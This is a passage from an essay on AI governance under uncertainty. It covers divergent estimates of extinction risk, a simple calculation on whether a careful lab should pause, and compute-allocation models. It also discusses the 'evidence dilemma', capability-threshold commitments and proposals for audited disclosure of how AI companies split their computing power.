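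Their objection is narrower than Kay and King's objection to probabilities for one-off events, and harder to answer. The tournaments show that people can give useful probabilities for unique events up to about a year ahead, but nobody can compile a similar record for forecasts of extinction. In the institute's study, the two groups' final forecasts differed by a factor of more than 160. A minister who averaged them would get 10 percent, which hardly anyone in either group had reason to believe.

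One reply is that policy doesn't need an accurate number. A sceptic in the study said that a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying should produce the same response as a 25 percent chance, because both are "too damn high". That is sensible for modest precautions, such as better security for model weights. The sceptic also concedes much of what Narayanan and Kapoor want, since a policy that is the same at 1 and 25 percent does not depend on the estimate. The difference between 0.12 and 20 percent matters much more for a drastic measure, such as halting AI research for a decade.

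*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) gives an example of a decision that people can make without settling their disagreement about the danger. In Gan's economic model, a company divides its computing power among making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. He asks whether computing power for extra safety research should come from customers or from capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, taking it from customers and using most of it early cuts the chance to 51 percent. If the chance is 25 percent, the same approach cuts it to 14 percent. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule he tested that also cuts capability research, and the threshold for choosing between the two sources is the same in both cases. People whose estimates of the danger differ threefold could therefore agree on where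 to find the computing power. They would still have to agree on how much service customers should give up, which is an input to the model.

I think the more useful reply is that rough probabilities can show which guess a decision depends on. This also seems to best fit how people in the field use them.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley defends Anthropic's strategy with a hypothetical example. If things go well 80 percent of the time when a careful company leads the race, but only 60 percent of the time when somebody else does, it would be a mistake for the careful company to stop alone.

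The calculation changes if stopping might persuade the others to stop. Let q be the chance that it would, and suppose that things go well 95 percent of the time if everyone stops. Stopping is then the better choice when

0.95q + 0.60(1 − q) > 0.80

which is true when q is above about 57 percent. Nobody should put much faith in the 80, the 60 or the 95. But someone who writes them down can see that the argument for carrying on assumes that rivals probably would not follow, and she can go and look for evidence about that.

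The dispute about numbers rests on a disagreement about what sort of thing AI is. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate their view that AI is a normal technology, by which they don't mean a dull or predictable one, and explain why it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will start improving itself in a loop within 2 to 10 years, and that the resulting systems will make calculations about what AI cannot do irrelevant. The record so far partly supports both sides, since AI's abilities grew faster than nearly everyone expected but the wider economy has barely changed. The early stages of such a loop should show up in companies' own figures on how much of their research AI does, so this part of the dispute is easier to investigate than the chance of extinction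 by 2100.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments may have to act before that investigation is finished. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma" and discusses it again in its second edition, from February 2026. A government that acts early may impose rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if it waits for firm evidence, that evidence may come from a disaster. Good evidence about AI risks takes a long time to gather, and AI systems change quickly in the meantime. For example, the models tested in the laboratory trial of novices were out of date by the time its results appeared.

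Deciding in advance which findings will trigger which actions can ease the dilemma. For example, a company might promise that if tests show its current model can carry out serious cyberattacks, it will not train a more capable one until it has better security. Nobody has to agree today on whether tests will show this. If the company keeps its word, outsiders no longer need to guess how it would respond, so one of the mysteries becomes a puzzle about test results.

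OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy of this type, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, "may meet" the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity. This evidence and the Hugging Face break-in led the company to strengthen its safeguards and slow down. So findings can change what a company does, though it is hard to tell how much of this change was due to the threshold and how much to embarrassment over the break-in.

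Such promises are also weak because the finding was uncertain, as the words "may meet" indicate, and the company interpreting it stood to lose by acting on it. Lifland thinks governments should be able to block training and releases, but accepts that they will have to make disputed judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Amodei's own condition is even vaguer. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but he doesn't say what finding would convince it.

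A trigger also works only if somebody notices the finding in time, and OpenAI discovered several of its incidents months after they happened. One remedy is to require a company to show that a model is safe before going further. Another is to slow down without waiting for any finding. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare a limit on the share of computing power that goes into capability research with a rule that researchers may use only older models. They slightly prefer the limit but would ideally have both, because the limit slows progress immediately and the rule has more effect later. But such measures also delay progress that would have been harmless.

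A promise can depend on rivals' choices as well as on test results. If Anthropic promised to extend its delay for as long as OpenAI matched it, OpenAI would know it could slow down without falling behind Anthropic. The promise would not bind Chinese companies, and each company would need to check that the other had slowed down.

### An excuse for not looking

Calling AI risk a mystery can do harm if people take it as a reason to stop collecting information. A company may be right that nobody can know how much AI will accelerate research over the next five years and still have the figures for last month. Officials are also tempted to accept that the future of AI is unknowable, because then they need not hire anyone to find out how well the labs protect their model weights.

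A demand for facts can also be an excuse for delay. Opponents of regulation can always ask for one more study, because the models keep changing. Officials can avoid this by setting a date for a decision and using whatever evidence they have by then. The opposite error, failing to keep records, can't be corrected later.

Collecting some of the most useful facts would be far less burdensome than a six-week delay. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much of their computing power goes to capability research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. He argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI down, even a waiting period, needs these audited reports, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden research on unmonitored machines.

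Such reports could help to answer the commenter's question of whether Anthropic's pause was real. They would also start to supply the history that is missing, according to the third premise. The next time a company announced a delay, its rivals' reports would show within a few months whether they had slowed down, carried on or sped up. The reports could not reveal whether China will pool its computing power or whether alignment is hard.
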